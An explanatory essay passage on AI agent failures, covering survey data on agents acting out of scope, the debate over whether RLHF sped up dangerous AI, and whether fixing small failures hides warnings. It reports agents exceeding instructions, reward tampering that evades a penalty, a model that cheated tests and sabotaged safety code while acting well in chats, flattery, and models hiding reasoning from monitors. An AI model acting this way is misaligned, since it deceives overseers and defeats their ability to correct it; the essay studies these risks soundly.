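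*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the most alarming recent figure, from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. In the survey, 29% had seen a measurable effect on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did serious harm. These two groups presumably make up the 65%, so more than half of the affected firms had stopped the problem in time. Cequence Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, commissioned the survey. Only 8% of organisations in the McKinsey survey described earlier reported an AI incident, but an agent can exceed its instructions without anyone calling it an incident.

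The share of firms that have ever seen a failure can rise while agents get safer. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions once in 10,000 tasks. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of seeing this happen. If a fix cuts the rate to once in 50,000 and the firm then runs 100,000 tasks, its chance rises to 86%.

Better monitoring also raises the number of reported failures. About 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. If these firms start keeping records, they will probably report more failures next year even if their agents behave better. Publication dates can mislead too. For example, OpenAI was still adding to its list of incidents months after most of them had happened.

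A more useful approach would be to measure the share of tasks that fail in a random sample, using the same method every few months. This would separate changes in the failure rate from changes in use and reporting, and a firm could multiply the share by its total number of tasks to estimate total failures.

Failures can also prevent further failures by leading firms to stop using AI. In the Cequence survey, firms had paused indefinitely or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots. But many firms left the abandoned agents' passwords and access in place, so an attacker could still exploit an agent that nobody was using.

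### The dispute over human feedback

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, worry less about the number of everyday failures than that fixing them will speed up the development of much more dangerous AI. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

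The case against their work has four premises:

1. RLHF made chatbots much more attractive to customers than other training methods would have.
2. The success of those chatbots brought in investment that would otherwise have come later or not at all.
3. Enough of that money went into more capable models to bring dangerous AI closer.
4. The harm from this is greater than the value of what safety researchers learned.

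The best-known defence is a 2023 post about the impact of RLHF research by Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He disputes the first premise, arguing that developers could have got most of the same benefit by training a model on examples of good conversations. He thinks ChatGPT became popular because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thinks the public would have noticed soon anyway, so ChatGPT's release changed the timing of investment more than the amount.

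On the fourth premise, Christiano argues that researchers learn more about hard alignment problems after implementing simple solutions. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, use RLHF's methods. He also thinks that holding back useful products would lead people to underestimate AI, and that progress would be more abrupt once they caught up.

The most detailed reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He and Christiano later agreed that the $10 billion was roughly 2% to 5% of all AI investment. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, so even the higher guess is less than four months. Habryka expected more of the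 money to go into building human-level AI than Christiano did, and worried that a race between Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023, seemed to support Habryka on the first premise. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that its behaviour showed how much worse the alternatives were commercially. Another commenter replied that it was trained badly, since it repeated itself more than some older models that also lacked RLHF. One product with an unknown training process can't settle the question. The GPT-4o episode in 2025 is better evidence that human feedback can increase use. Users came back more often to a version trained partly on user ratings, though they may have been responding to flattery or to other changes.

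Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence undermines itself, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm too. His defence therefore depends on a few months' head start being worth more to safety research than to AI companies, and nobody has measured its value to either.

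The earlier evidence on adoption gives the critics only limited support. Businesses on Ramp started paying for AI at a fairly steady rate whichever supplier was improving fastest, which suggests that one fix seldom changes total demand. But RLHF helped turn a text predictor that mostly interested programmers into something anyone could use, so it was closer to a fix that ends a hold on adoption than to one that only reduces errors in an existing product.

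By 2026, the argument had partly moved from sales to AI's role in building its successors, which was the first reason Amodei gave in September for slowing down. Anthropic was already using its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding. A fix that makes a coding agent more reliable could therefore speed up the next model even if no customer ever pays for it. Amodei wants companies to agree on a slower pace, which is different from leaving their products unreliable. This is compatible with Christiano's view that making AI worse at helping people is a poor way to buy time.

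### Losing early warnings

Fixing small failures could also remove the signs that a larger one is coming. Suppose the same flaw causes a small, visible failure once in 1,000 uses and a disaster once in 100,000. On average, there are 100 warnings for each disaster. If a developer trains away only the small failures, until they happen once in 100,000 uses, there is one warning per disaster and disasters are as frequent as before. If the developer fixes the flaw itself and both kinds of failure become 100 times rarer, there are still 100 warnings per disaster.

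So the danger comes from fixes that stop a bad behaviour without removing its cause. In an example from one reply to Christiano, an AI learns to tamper with the source of its own reward, and its developer stops this by penalising it whenever it gets close. But a more capable AI could learn everything it needed for tampering through harmless-looking exploration, without triggering the penalty, and the developer would wrongly believe the problem was fixed.

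Christiano replies to this kind of worry that developers can still train versions without the fix and study those. RLHF also lets researchers create realistic failures on purpose, for example by giving a model a supervisor that it can fool. So fixing the product that customers use doesn't have to hide the problem from researchers, as long as the developer keeps looking for it.

An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 supports both sides. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the tests. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed the problem. But studying the cheating also led the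 researchers to a way of preventing the more serious misbehaviour. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways.

Warnings are useful only if someone records and acts on them. California halved Cruise's fleet in San Francisco after a collision with a fire engine, but the crash that ended the service came less than two months later. Firms that can't reconstruct what their agents did last month can learn little from a near-miss.

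The worries about lost warnings and a rising total of failures also conflict. If use grows faster than the failure rate falls, as in the example with 20 failures instead of 10, there are more small failures to learn from. If the total falls, there are fewer warnings but also less harm. Both worries can be right only if visible failures become rarer while serious ones become more common. The employees who spoke to Axios in November described one way this could happen. They said some unreleased models hide their reasoning from monitors, and a model that conceals its misbehaviour would look fixed.
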